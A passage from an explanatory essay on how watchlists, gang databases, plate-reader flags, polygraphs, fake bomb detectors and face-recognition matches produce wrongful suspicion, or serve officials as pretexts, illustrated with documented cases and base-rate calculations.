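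The number of wrong names on a list can depend more on how slowly agencies remove them than on how carelessly they add them. If agencies add *n* wrong names a year and remove a share *r* of all the wrong names each year, the number on the list settles at *n*/*r*. If they add 1,000 a year, it settles at 2,000 when they remove half of all the wrong names each year, and at 50,000 when they remove 2%.

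Innocent people produce little evidence that would clear them. Suppose one listed person in 100 is a real threat, and that a real threat has a 5% chance each year of doing something that reveals it. If a person does nothing suspicious for a year, the chance that they are a threat falls from 1% to 0.95%. After ten such years it is still 0.6%. An official who thought a 1% chance was enough to justify watching someone is unlikely to stop at 0.6%.

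Secrecy also prevents the people on the list from correcting it. Travellers can complain to the Department of Homeland Security, but most receive a reply that neither confirms nor denies that they are listed. Since 2015 the government has told Americans who are refused boarding whether they are on the No Fly List, the part of the watchlist that bars people from flights. They still struggle to contest the evidence because much of it is classified, as PCLOB's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Terrorist Watchlist Report* (2025) acknowledges.

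One mistake on the No Fly List was discovered only through a lawsuit. In 2004 an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the list by ticking the boxes on a form the wrong way round. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. The agent learned of his error in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath, and in 2014 a judge ordered the government to correct its records.

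Police gang databases can have the same faults. In 2016, California's state auditor examined CalGang, a database shared by police forces across the state, which then listed more than 150,000 people. Officers could add anyone who met two criteria from a list that included wearing gang clothing and being seen with known gang members, so adding one person could make it easier to add their friends. The rules required deletion after five years, but each new entry restarted that period, so someone whom officers kept stopping might never be removed.

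The auditor checked 100 people's records and found that 13 people should not have been in the database on the evidence available. Police lacked adequate support for 23% of the criteria they had entered in those records. The whole database listed 42 people as under a year old when officers entered them, 28 of them for admitting that they belonged to a gang. More than 600 people had deletion dates beyond the five-year limit, some more than a century away. California has since put the database under the state's justice department and given people a way to challenge their entries. In 2020, the state barred police from using records entered by Los Angeles officers, after allegations that some officers had falsified them.

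### The defence that a list only prompts a closer look

Russ Travers, who helped create the terrorism watchlist, told CBS News that being on it "doesn't mean they're a terrorist", only that an agency thinks the person "needs a closer look". On this view, a low standard is reasonable because the list merely decides whom officials examine, and the examination catches the mistakes. The oversight board notes that Congress and the intelligence agencies credit the list with helping find and arrest suspected terrorists. The harm is small when a closer look is brief and can end the matter, as with London's ten false face-matching alerts.

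The closer look that the watchlist prompts is often long and inconclusive. The consequences include travel delays and refused boarding, according to HSToday's *7 Ways to Check Your Status on the Terrorism Watchlist*. Several Muslim men have alleged that FBI agents used the No Fly List to press them to inform. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a group of American citizens who described long detentions at the border. It held that such delays did not infringe any constitutionally protected liberty, so the government did not owe them a better way to contest their listing.

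Local lists have had consequences beyond extra scrutiny. Three California police agencies told the state auditor that they used CalGang to screen people for jobs or military service. Deputies in Pasco County, Florida, made repeated visits to people on a list kept by the sheriff's office. In Chicago, officers visited high scorers to warn them and offer social services. Under the city's rules, anyone who had received such a warning could face harsher charges after a later arrest, even with no prior convictions. Chicago police also put scores in arrest reports and sometimes sent them to prosecutors, without instructions on how to use them.

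A check that finds nothing does not necessarily count in the person's favour. Government guidance from 2013, which *The Intercept* published the following year, encourages officers who meet someone on the watchlist to collect details such as travel plans and identity documents. If they search a traveller and release him, his file records another encounter but no finding that he is harmless.

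## Outputs used as a pretext for decisions already made

A closer look can clear an innocent person only if the official who takes it is willing to change his mind. Sometimes he has already decided to act for other reasons, and cites the AI's output as a pretext that a judge, a superior or the public will accept.

### The counterfactual test

An output was a pretext if the official would have treated the person the same way had the output been different, and would have cited something else as the reason.

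An official who uses an output as a pretext chooses the victim first and then looks for an output to justify the choice, so a more accurate tool protects the victim only if the official can't find another excuse. When officials are instead indifferent to accuracy, the output still determines whom they harm. In the officers' account of Lavender, a man with a low enough score would not have been on the list, even if nobody cared much whether the score was right.

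Nobody can rerun events with a different output, so evidence that an output was a pretext has to come from emails, orders and the sequence of events. It also helps to know whether an output in the person's favour would have counted. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, quotes a Chicago police training slide that told officers not to let face-recognition software "become exculpatory evidence". There is a fair reason for that advice, since a face search can fail to match the right person. But if a department also arrests people based on a match, the search can only count against a suspect.

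### Why errors make a better pretext

An official who wants a flag on a particular innocent person needs a tool that produces false positives. Suppose he has 20 checks to choose from, covering things like travel, bank transfers and phone contacts, and each wrongly flags 10% of innocent people. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one check flags the person is

1 − 0.9^20 = 88%.

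Seven checks are enough for a better than even chance.

A flag found by running 20 checks on someone is also much weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each check flags 90% of real targets and 10% of innocent people. A judge who hears about one flag, and assumes the official ran one check, will multiply the odds that the person is a target by nine. But a real target is almost certain to set off at least one of the 20 checks, and an innocent person has an 88% chance of doing so. The flag therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

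| False-positive rate of each check | Innocent person flagged at least once in 20 checks | Apparent effect of a flag on the odds | Real effect if the official ran all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | × 9 | × 1.1 |
| 1% | 18% | × 90 | × 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 2% | × 900 | × 50 |

If the checks were as accurate as those in the last row, the official would usually find nothing to use. But the 88% is probably too high for real checks, because their errors tend to overlap. Someone who travels in unusual ways may also spend in unusual ways, while someone with ordinary habits may pass all 20 checks.

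A wrong flag can also be hard to disprove, particularly if it predicts a crime that nobody has committed yet or if the criteria are secret. An official who would otherwise have to defend arresting a man on a hunch can point to the computer, say that he followed procedure, and blame the supplier for any mistake. If the tool is known to make accidental errors, a deliberate error looks like another of them.

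A tool is most useful as a pretext when it is often wrong but has a reputation for being right. Without that reputation, it would be like a coin toss, which can produce flags on demand but which no judge would accept.

### Red health codes in Henan

The clearest case comes from China during the COVID-19 pandemic, when residents had to show a coloured code on their phones to travel or enter public places. A red code was meant only for infected people and their close contacts, according to the news site Sixth Tone. In 2022, customers of four rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their savings, and many set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. Several told Chang and Luo that their codes turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station (*Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*, 2022).

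The city's Communist Party discipline commission found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 446 of them when they scanned codes at particular sites. Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that two senior members of the city's pandemic command made the decision and three other officials carried it out. One of the two was deputy secretary of the party committee that oversees the police and courts, and the other ran the city's Youth League. They "decided without authorisation" to stop the depositors from travelling, according to the statement quoted by Asia Financial. The deputy secretary lost his party post, and the others received lighter penalties.

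These officials wanted to keep the protesters away, and a negative virus test would not have changed their minds. *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, published by the state newspaper China Daily, gives the motive as "non-epidemic reasons". Governments rarely document a pretext this plainly, although the finding blames only five city officials. About two weeks later, more depositors reported red codes. Many said the codes turned green as soon as they called the city's hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022).

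An accuracy figure would not have revealed any of this. Zhengzhou has more than 12 million residents, so 1,317 wrong red codes would be a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, and officials produced those errors on purpose. The Henan case therefore shows that people can use a tool as a pretext, but not that the tool has to be unreliable. The codes' reliability may even have exposed the scheme, since it was hard to believe that so many people with frozen accounts at the same few banks had caught the virus at once. If codes had often turned red at random, the officials could have blamed a glitch.

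### Traffic stops in the United States

American police rarely need software to find a pretext, because they can use so many traffic rules. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), plainclothes drug officers in Washington, D.C., had stopped a truck that waited too long at a stop sign, turned without signalling and drove off fast, and they saw crack cocaine inside. The two defendants argued that the traffic offences were only an excuse. The Supreme Court held unanimously that under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, officers may stop a driver whatever their real motive if they have good grounds to believe he broke a traffic rule. A driver who thinks they chose him because of his race can still claim unequal treatment, but he has to prove it.

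The counterfactual test therefore does not affect whether such a stop is lawful under the Fourth Amendment. Washington State is stricter. Its supreme court ruled in 1999 that pretextual stops violate the state's own constitution, but in 2012 it ruled that an officer with two motives may make a stop if the traffic offence was an independent reason for it.

*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes a surveillance programme built by the US Border Patrol, part of CBP, that relies on pretextual stops. Cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels, record number plates far from the border. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents can then ask local police to stop the driver for something else, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener. Officers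 call these "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops.

Here the traffic offence is the pretext and the flag is the real reason for stopping the driver. Under the test, the Border Patrol's use of its algorithm therefore looks more like indifference, or like trust if agents believe the flags. But the pretext still hides the algorithm's errors, because a driver who never learns about the flag can't show that it was wrong. Laperruque calls this use of a pretext parallel construction, which means giving a court a second explanation for an investigation in order to conceal the first. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol tried to keep the programme out of court records and even proposed dropping charges rather than reveal details of its cameras.

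In March 2022 Alek Schott, who sells oilfield supplies, was driving home to Houston after one night in a town nearer the border. Joel Babb, a Bexar County deputy acting on a tip from federal agents who had tracked the trip, stopped him for drifting out of his lane. Schott refused to let him search the truck, so Babb called for a drug dog. Officers searched for about 40 minutes and found nothing. Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) reports, largely from Schott's legal complaint, that Babb told him searches turn up nothing "nine times out of ten".

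If one search in ten finds something, searching is worthwhile for the deputies as long as they lose less from a fruitless search than a ninth of what they gain from a successful one. They apparently lost very little from a fruitless search. According to the lawsuit, when Schott complained, the sheriff's office told him to sue if he didn't like how it worked.

In September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable. Putman (2026) reports in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* that the verdict centred on evidence that the lane offence never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. Schott had a dashboard camera. If he had touched the line, the stop itself would probably have been lawful under *Whren*, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that police may not prolong a stop to wait for a dog without separate grounds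 for suspicion.

Some flagged drivers are carrying something illegal. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) describes Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which also study people's financial activity. One team flagged Kyle Olson as he drove across Montana. A highway patrol sergeant stopped him and told him the reason was a partly obstructed number plate. Olson had cannabis products in the car, and prosecutors charged him with driving under the influence and later with intending to distribute drugs. He learned about the financial flag only from a document the prosecution had to hand over.

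Nobody outside the agency knows how often the flags are right. One former agent told Tau and Burke that 85% led to contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another area knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. CBP says a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and the Constitution govern its use of plate readers. It says it withholds operational details for national security reasons. It also defended the financial analysis in statements to 404 Media, according to Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (2026).

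A stop can be expensive for the driver or his employer even when the search finds nothing illegal. In February 2025 an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo at the Border Patrol's request, officially for driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone. The search turned up no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash from his employer's customers. Prosecutors never charged him, and his employer estimates the legal fees at $20,000.

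The practice may be spreading beyond the border agencies. *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026), an analysis for the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that Flock Safety has advertised software that looks for suspicious travel patterns in its network of plate readers. Stanley also interviewed Grace Knowles, whom an officer stopped on a road trip in September 2025, supposedly for staying too long in the left lane. The officer doubted that she had been in New Orleans because his system, which had a gap in its data, had no record of her there. She showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum to prove it, and he then told her about her "suspicious travel patterns".

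Courts disagree about warrantless police searches of license plate data. *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (Menconi, 2026) reports that a California judge dismissed a challenge to such searches of San Jose's plate records in early October 2026. Within days, Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) reported that a federal judge had called the Flock system "indiscriminate mass surveillance".

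### Drug-detection dogs

The dog's alert in Schott's case served a different purpose from the plate flag. Babb wanted to search the truck and Schott had refused, but an alert would give Babb legal grounds to search it anyway. Body camera footage shows the handler gesturing upward and the dog then putting its paws on the truck. The handler recorded this as an alert.

In a 2011 study, Lisa Lit and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, measured how much handlers' beliefs can influence alerts. Eighteen teams of dogs and handlers made 144 searches of rooms in a church. The researchers told the handlers that drugs or explosives might be hidden there and that red paper marked some of the spots. There were no drugs or explosives, only sausages and tennis balls hidden in some rooms as decoys, so every alert was false. The teams reported 225 alerts, and only 21 searches had none. Handlers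 reported more alerts at the red paper than at the decoys, so their expectations seem to have mattered more than the decoys' effect on the dogs.

The handlers reported the alerts themselves, so the study can't show whether the dogs responded to cues or the handlers saw what they expected. Police aren't normally told that drugs are present, so the error rate on the road should be lower, though a discreet tip from a federal agent comes fairly close to being told. In records from suburban Chicago that the *Chicago Tribune* analysed in 2011, searches after an alert found drugs or drug equipment 44% of the time, and 27% of the time when the driver was Hispanic.

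American courts do not require such field records. Florida's supreme court had required the police to produce a dog's record of false alerts, but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). If a genuine organisation has certified the dog in a controlled test, or the dog has recently completed a training programme, a court may presume that its alert justifies a search, unless the defendant offers contrary evidence. The justices reasoned that a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the alert wrong, because the dog may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. That is true, but the same possibility makes a false alert almost impossible to prove.

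The defendant may argue that the handler cued the dog, deliberately or not. He needs evidence for this, usually video. A certificate from a controlled test is little help to him, because the test measures how the dog performs when nobody wants a particular result.

### Pasco County's predicted offenders

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used a scoring system, meant to predict who would commit crimes, to choose whom its deputies would visit repeatedly. The *Tampa Bay Times*, which exposed the programme in 2020, found that deputies had gone looking for one 15-year-old at least 21 times in about five months. If families did not cooperate, deputies wrote tickets for missing house numbers or tall grass, according to the Institute for Justice (2021), a law firm that sued on behalf of four residents. A former deputy said the orders were to "make their lives miserable until they move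 or sue".

The Institute for Justice (2025) also cites an email in which a deputy said the aim was to "get them to move away or go to prison". In a performance review, another deputy boasted of giving one mother so many citations that she was evicted.

The tickets were a pretext, because a family with short grass would presumably have got a ticket for something else. The list itself is harder to classify as one. A person with a lower score would probably have been left alone, so the score determined who the victims were. But the deputies wanted to drive people out, not to test the predictions, and they could always cite a prediction of future crime as a reason to return. The programme needed no sophisticated technology. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) quotes the residents' lawyer calling it "a glorified Excel spreadsheet".

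The sheriff settled in December 2024, just before the trial. His office agreed that it had violated the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments, and a sheriffs' insurance fund paid $105,000, according to the local television station WFLA. He also promised never to restart the programme. His office had told the court a year earlier that it was phasing the programme out. In a statement to Reason, the office said it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe".

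### The No Fly List as leverage

Muslim men accused the FBI of using the No Fly List to recruit informants, which is a different kind of pretext. They said agents kept them on a list meant for dangerous people because they had refused to inform on their religious communities. Days before a hearing in 2015, the government told them it knew of no reason they should be unable to fly.

Their case, *Tanzin v. Tanvir*, reached the Supreme Court, which ruled unanimously in December 2020 that a law protecting religious freedom lets people sue federal officials personally for damages. The ruling did not address whether the allegations were true. A lower court then dismissed the suit because the agents had qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they broke a clearly established rule. An appeals court agreed in 2024, partly because the men had not told the agents that their objections were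 religious, and the allegations never went to trial.

Yonas Fikre, an American who attended a mosque in Portland, Oregon, also said that agents offered to help get him off the No Fly List if he became an informant. The government later removed him without explanation and argued that his lawsuit was therefore moot, but in 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let it continue.

If agents did make such offers, that would be strong evidence of a pretext, since a man too dangerous to board a plane doesn't become safe by agreeing to report on his mosque. The government might reply that cooperation helps it learn whether someone is dangerous. That would justify interviewing him, but hardly keeping him off planes because he declined.

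### Would officials have found another excuse?

One objection is that a determined official doesn't need these tools. Babb said in a deposition that there are "thousands of things" for which Texas police can stop a vehicle. A former Border Patrol official told Tau and Burke that the plate programme is a more sophisticated version of what agents always did, which was to follow a hunch and find a legal basis for the stop. On this view, officials would harm the same people without the tool, which changes only what they write in their reports.

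An official could probably find another excuse to punish the person he most wants to punish, but he is much less likely to do so for the thousandth person on his list, because excuses take time. With 1,000 hours, he can go after 50 people if building each case takes 20 hours, or 4,000 if he can cite a flag in 15 minutes. Henan's officials could hardly have found a separate excuse for each of 1,317 people before the protest, especially when some were as far away as Liaoning. The plate network likewise lets an agent follow up hunches about cars hundreds of miles away.

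There is some direct evidence that people use pretexts more often when they are easier to find. Stephen Rushin and Griffin Edwards (2021) studied millions of stops by Washington State's highway patrol before and after a 2012 ruling relaxed the state's ban on pretextual stops. After the ruling, stops of drivers of colour rose relative to stops of white drivers, mainly in daylight, when officers can see who is driving. The ruling should have had no effect if officers had already been able to find a lawful excuse for every stop they wanted to make. The study concerns a legal rule rather than a detection tool, but both make an excuse easier to find.

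An output can also provide legal cover. A certified drug dog's alert usually entitles a deputy to search a truck that he could not legally search on a hunch. In Henan, the red code automatically restricted the depositors, so nobody had to sign an order against them.

A tool may also make subordinates more willing to cooperate. Station staff who might have hesitated to hold back angry savers on a party official's word had no obvious reason to question a red code, though this is a guess, because nobody seems to have asked them what they believed. When depositors did gather in Zhengzhou, police and white-shirted thugs beat many of them and put dozens in hospital, according to the political scientist Patricia Thornton. Force required far more people, all of whom knew what they were doing, and it was much harder to pass off as public health than a red code.

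The evidence is weakest on whether a tool's errors, rather than the tool itself, make pretexts more common. The calculation for 20 checks shows how errors could do this, and the dog study shows that a handler's expectations can produce false alerts. But Henan's officials falsified the output themselves, and in the Texas and Montana stops the software chose the drivers. A better test would compare stops and searches in counties that began receiving plate-pattern tips at different times, though the agencies keep those dates secret. A pretext that works is recorded as an ordinary traffic stop, so most of the known cases are ones that failed. They came to light because someone had a dashboard camera or a good lawyer, or was one of 1,317 victims.

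## Tools that take effect because people believe in them

An official who uses a tool's output as a pretext needs other people to believe in the tool, and sometimes their belief is enough to produce a result. A suspect who thinks a lie detector works may confess to an officer who knows it doesn't. An officer who believes in the tool can jail the wrong person in good faith.

### What a polygraph is good for

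The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) distinguishes a tool's validity, meaning whether its outputs are right, from its utility, meaning whether it gets its user a result. The council reviewed the evidence on polygraphs because the US Department of Energy was using them to screen laboratory staff for spies. A polygraph typically records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Fear can affect all of these, so a frightened person can fail while telling the truth. There is some evidence that truthful people react like liars when others already believe they are guilty.

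The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph that performed better than the research gave any reason to expect.

| | Threshold that catches most spies | Threshold that limits false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 99.5% |

The second threshold has a high accuracy figure but misses eight spies. The council concluded that federal agencies should not rely on polygraphs to screen their staff.

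The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening might deter spies, prompt admissions and reassure the public. It said that any technique can do this, whether or not it is valid, if people think that it probably catches liars and that failing it has serious consequences. The evidence for this was indirect, since nobody had properly measured what polygraph programmes achieve. The council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with an inert machine they mistake for one.

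An inaccurate test can still deter people, because deterrence depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. Suppose an employee would gain *G* by selling secrets and lose *F* if the test caught him, and he believes the chance of that is *q*. He refrains if *qF* > *G*, whatever the test's real detection rate. If *F* is three times *G*, he refrains as long as he believes *q* is above one in three. At the second threshold in the table, the test catches one spy in five, so it deters him only if he overestimates its detection rate.

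Belief can also mislead the agency. The council worried that officials who trusted the polygraph would relax other precautions. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for nine years, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991.

Belief in lie detectors does more direct harm in a police interview. Officers in nearly all American states may lie to suspects about lie detector results, according to the Policing Project at New York University's law school. In 1973 Connecticut police told 18-year-old Peter Reilly that he had failed a polygraph test about his mother's murder. He began to doubt his memory and signed a confession. A jury convicted him of manslaughter, and prosecutors dropped the case only after evidence emerged that he had been elsewhere.

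### The bogus pipeline

Psychologists have tested how people respond to a machine that measures nothing. In 1971, Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described this method, which they called the bogus pipeline because researchers pretend to have a direct line to what someone really thinks. The participant fills in a harmless questionnaire, which the researchers secretly copy. They attach electrodes to him and tell him that the machine detects his true attitudes from tiny muscle signals. To convince him, they make its dial reproduce his questionnaire answers. Then they ask about something sensitive and have him guess what the dial will show. Since he expects the machine to expose a lie, he has a reason to tell the truth.

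The method works. *Twenty years of bogus pipeline research* (Roese and Jamieson, 1993) combined 31 studies and found that people attached to the machine described themselves less favorably than people who only answered the questions. The effect was larger when participants had to guess the machine's output. *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity*, a meta-analysis by Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley, found that more people admitted to smoking frequently under a bogus pipeline.

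In a 2003 experiment, Michele Alexander and Terri Fisher asked about 200 American students how many sexual partners they had had. Women reported an average of 2.6 when they thought someone might see their answers, 3.4 when they answered anonymously, and 4.4 when they were attached to a fake lie detector. Men's averages stayed close to 4 in all three conditions. The groups were small and nobody could check the answers, so the higher numbers may not be more accurate.

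These experiments undermine the argument from unreliability even when the misuser wants correct information. He can get it with a machine whose outputs are worthless, because the information comes from the frightened person. An interrogator with the brain decoder described earlier might learn more from a prisoner's fear of it than from the text it produced. But this works only while people believe in the machine, which gives rulers a reason to exaggerate their surveillance. The National Research Council expected a technique to become less useful in the long run if evidence showed it was invalid.

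### Canada's "fruit machine"

From the 1950s the Canadian government tried to remove gay men and lesbians from the civil service, the police and the armed forces, on the theory that Soviet agents could blackmail them. In the early 1960s it paid Frank Robert Wake, a psychologist at Carleton University, to develop a scientific test for homosexuality. His apparatus, which police officers nicknamed the "fruit machine", photographed people's pupils as they looked at pictures of partly clothed and naked men and women. If a man's pupils widened when he looked at pictures of men, that was supposed to show he was gay.

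Wake never got the machine to work. Pupils change size only slightly, and they respond to a picture's brightness as well as its subject. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police also struggled to recruit heterosexual volunteers for comparison, because officers were afraid the machine would label them gay. The government abandoned the project in 1967.

The fruit machine played almost no part in Canada's purge of suspected gay men and lesbians, though people often cite it as bad science that ruined careers. No one is known to have lost a job because of a pupil reading. By the late 1960s the police had files on about 9,000 suspected gay men and lesbians. *The Canadian War on Queers* (Kinsman and Gentile, 2010) describes how officers built these files through surveillance, informants and interrogations in which they pressed people to name others. The dismissals continued into the 1990s, long after the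 fruit machine project had ended. In 2017 the government apologised and agreed to pay up to C$145 million to settle a lawsuit.

The project may have made the policy look more respectable to the officials who ran it, but that can't be measured. A test that worked would probably have done far more harm, since it could have found people no informant knew about. On this point, the case supports the argument from unreliability.

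### Fake bomb detectors

The ADE 651, a second device that didn't work, did much more damage. It was a plastic handle with a swivelling aerial, and James McCormick, the British businessman who sold it, claimed the aerial would point towards explosives. It had no working electronics. McCormick had started out by relabelling a novelty golf-ball finder that cost about $20. Iraq spent tens of millions of pounds on the ADE 651, and police at Baghdad's checkpoints waved it at cars instead of searching them. On each of three days in the second half of 2009, vehicle bombs got through and killed about a hundred people or more.

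Nobody can show which of those vehicles had passed an ADE 651 check. When a British judge sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison for fraud in 2013, he said that the false sense of security had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries. The earlier formula for total harm omits such deaths because it is based on the assumption that a missed target harms nobody. That assumption holds when the target is a dissident, but a bomb that goes undetected can still kill people.

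A similar device, the GT200, also led to arrests. Its aerial swings when the person holding it tilts a hand slightly, often without noticing, so it tends to point wherever that person already suspects something. The Thai army used it against insurgents in the country's south, where soldiers pointed it at people, houses and vehicles. Human rights campaigners said soldiers had detained hundreds of people this way. In February 2010 the Thai government had operators search for explosives hidden in one of four boxes. They chose the right box in four of 20 trials, while guessing would have been right in about five.

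The army's commander defended the GT200 even after that test, citing his soldiers' experience in the field. Iraqi police kept using the ADE 651 until July 2016, three years after McCormick's conviction. The prime minister ordered them to stop after a bomb in Baghdad killed about 300 people that month. Not all of this persistence was sincere, since the Iraqi general who had championed the ADE 651 went to prison over corruption in the purchase.

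### Algorithms and accusations

Unlike these aerials, AI tools are often right, which makes it easier to trust them too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. The students missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. Students without the aid did better at the monitoring task. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice from a decision aid made clinicians 26% more likely to reach a wrong decision.

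Alicia von Schenk and colleagues (2024) studied how a lie-detection algorithm affects people's willingness to accuse each other of lying. They collected true and false statements about weekend plans from 986 people and trained a language model to tell them apart. The model classified about 67% of statements correctly, compared with about 47% for human judges. More than 2,000 other participants then judged statements for money. Half the statements were lies, but without the algorithm people accused the writer of lying only about 20% of the time.

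Some participants always saw the model's prediction. They made an accusation in 13% of cases when the model rated the statement true, and in more than 40% when it rated the statement a lie. Others could choose whether to see the prediction, and about a third chose to see it. When the prediction was "lie", 84% of this group made the accusation, although they were not generally more inclined to accuse people. The study's explanation is that people normally hesitate to accuse because a false accusation has social consequences, and an algorithm lets them shift some of the responsibility.

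If the model is equally good at recognising truth and lies, it flags 33% of honest statements as lies. An honest writer judged by someone who asked for the prediction would then be accused about 28% of the time (0.33 × 0.84), not counting accusations made when the model predicted the truth. In a setting where 5% of statements are lies, only one flag in ten would be correct. The participants were strangers playing for small sums, and a detective has time to check, so these percentages will not carry over to police work.

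### Angela Lipps

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had time to check a face-recognition match but did not. In April and May 2025, a woman using a fake identity card defrauded several banks in the area. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photograph through face-recognition software, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). West Fargo police shared the lead with Fargo police, who were investigating similar thefts.

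West Fargo police did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. Fargo police sent theirs to the prosecutor on 2 June. A judge issued a warrant on 1 July, and officers in Tennessee arrested Lipps on 14 July while she was babysitting. She says she had never been to North Dakota.

Tennessee held her for 108 days, but authorities there were also dealing with alleged probation violations from an older, unrelated case, so it is debatable how much of that time was due to the face match. On 30 October she arrived at the jail in Fargo, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. The police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) lists no interview with her until 19 December, 158 days after her arrest. Her lawyer had bank records showing that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. The prosecutor dropped the charges,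 and the jail released her on 23 December according to the police, or on Christmas Eve according to her. She had four cents and no coat, and she says she lost her home and her car.

In March 2026 the Fargo police first said they had used the right safeguards. Dave Zibolski, then the police chief, pointed out that the prosecutor had reviewed the case and that a judge had found probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. A week later he admitted mistakes. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that his detectives had assumed West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures of the woman in the bank, but it had used only the fake card. Zibolski conceded that the photograph on such a card might not show the person using it. He apologised for the damage to public trust but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still active.

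The software may have been right, because the thief may have put a picture of Lipps on the card. In that case, even perfectly accurate software would not have prevented the arrest. A detective, a prosecutor and a judge each reviewed the case, but this did not help because the prosecutor and the judge relied on the detective's work. According to the complaint, comparing Lipps with the surveillance footage would have shown that the woman in it had a different build, face and tattoos.

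Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026, alleging false arrest, malicious prosecution and poor training. She does not allege in the complaint that Heck ran the software himself. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.

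*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a similar case in Jacksonville, Florida, where deputies handcuffed "Nick", a 38-year-old supermarket manager, in front of customers and accused him of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online. He was innocent, but the case cost him $45,000 and a court ordered him separated from his daughter. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the police had treated possible facial recognition matches as probable cause. A second man, Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, is suing because police arrested him for an alleged crime in nearby Jacksonville Beach, which he says he had never visited. His *First Amended Complaint* (ACLU, 2026) alleges that officers "built a case to confirm" the match instead of testing it.

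CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. The real number is probably higher, because defendants often don't learn that police used the technology.

### Whether warnings and reviews help

Publishing a tool's error rate can correct a deployer who trusts the tool too much, but not one who is indifferent to its errors. Suppose a police force thinks that 90% of a tool's flags are right when only 10% are. If a wrong arrest harms the force as much as a right one benefits it, then by the earlier rule it needs a precision of 50%, so it will stop using the tool once it learns the true figure. If a wrong arrest does the force only a hundredth as much harm, it needs a precision of about 1% and will carry on. Publishing the error rate changes the decision only if the precision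 the deployer needs lies between the true figure and the one it believed.

Fargo looks more like a case of misplaced trust, since the police changed their rules. A temporary order limited face recognition to criminal investigators, required a commander's approval and barred searches by other local forces, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). But the chief did not learn how the match was made until March 2026, almost three months after her release. The police would presumably have asked sooner if they had cared much about wrong arrests.

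General warnings seem to do little. The company that made the software used on Lipps says police must corroborate its matches independently, as Vagle (2026) notes in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, and many police forces have the same rule. But in January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that 15 of the 23 American police departments whose records it could examine in detail had arrested people after a face match without other evidence linking them to the crime. In November 2026 Britain's police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know that matches from stored images were intelligence and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Only a small number of cases led to inappropriate action.

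Specific training does somewhat better. In a later flight-simulator study, Skitka and colleagues taught participants about automation bias. Afterwards they were less likely to follow wrong advice, but just as likely to miss problems the system had not reported. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors.

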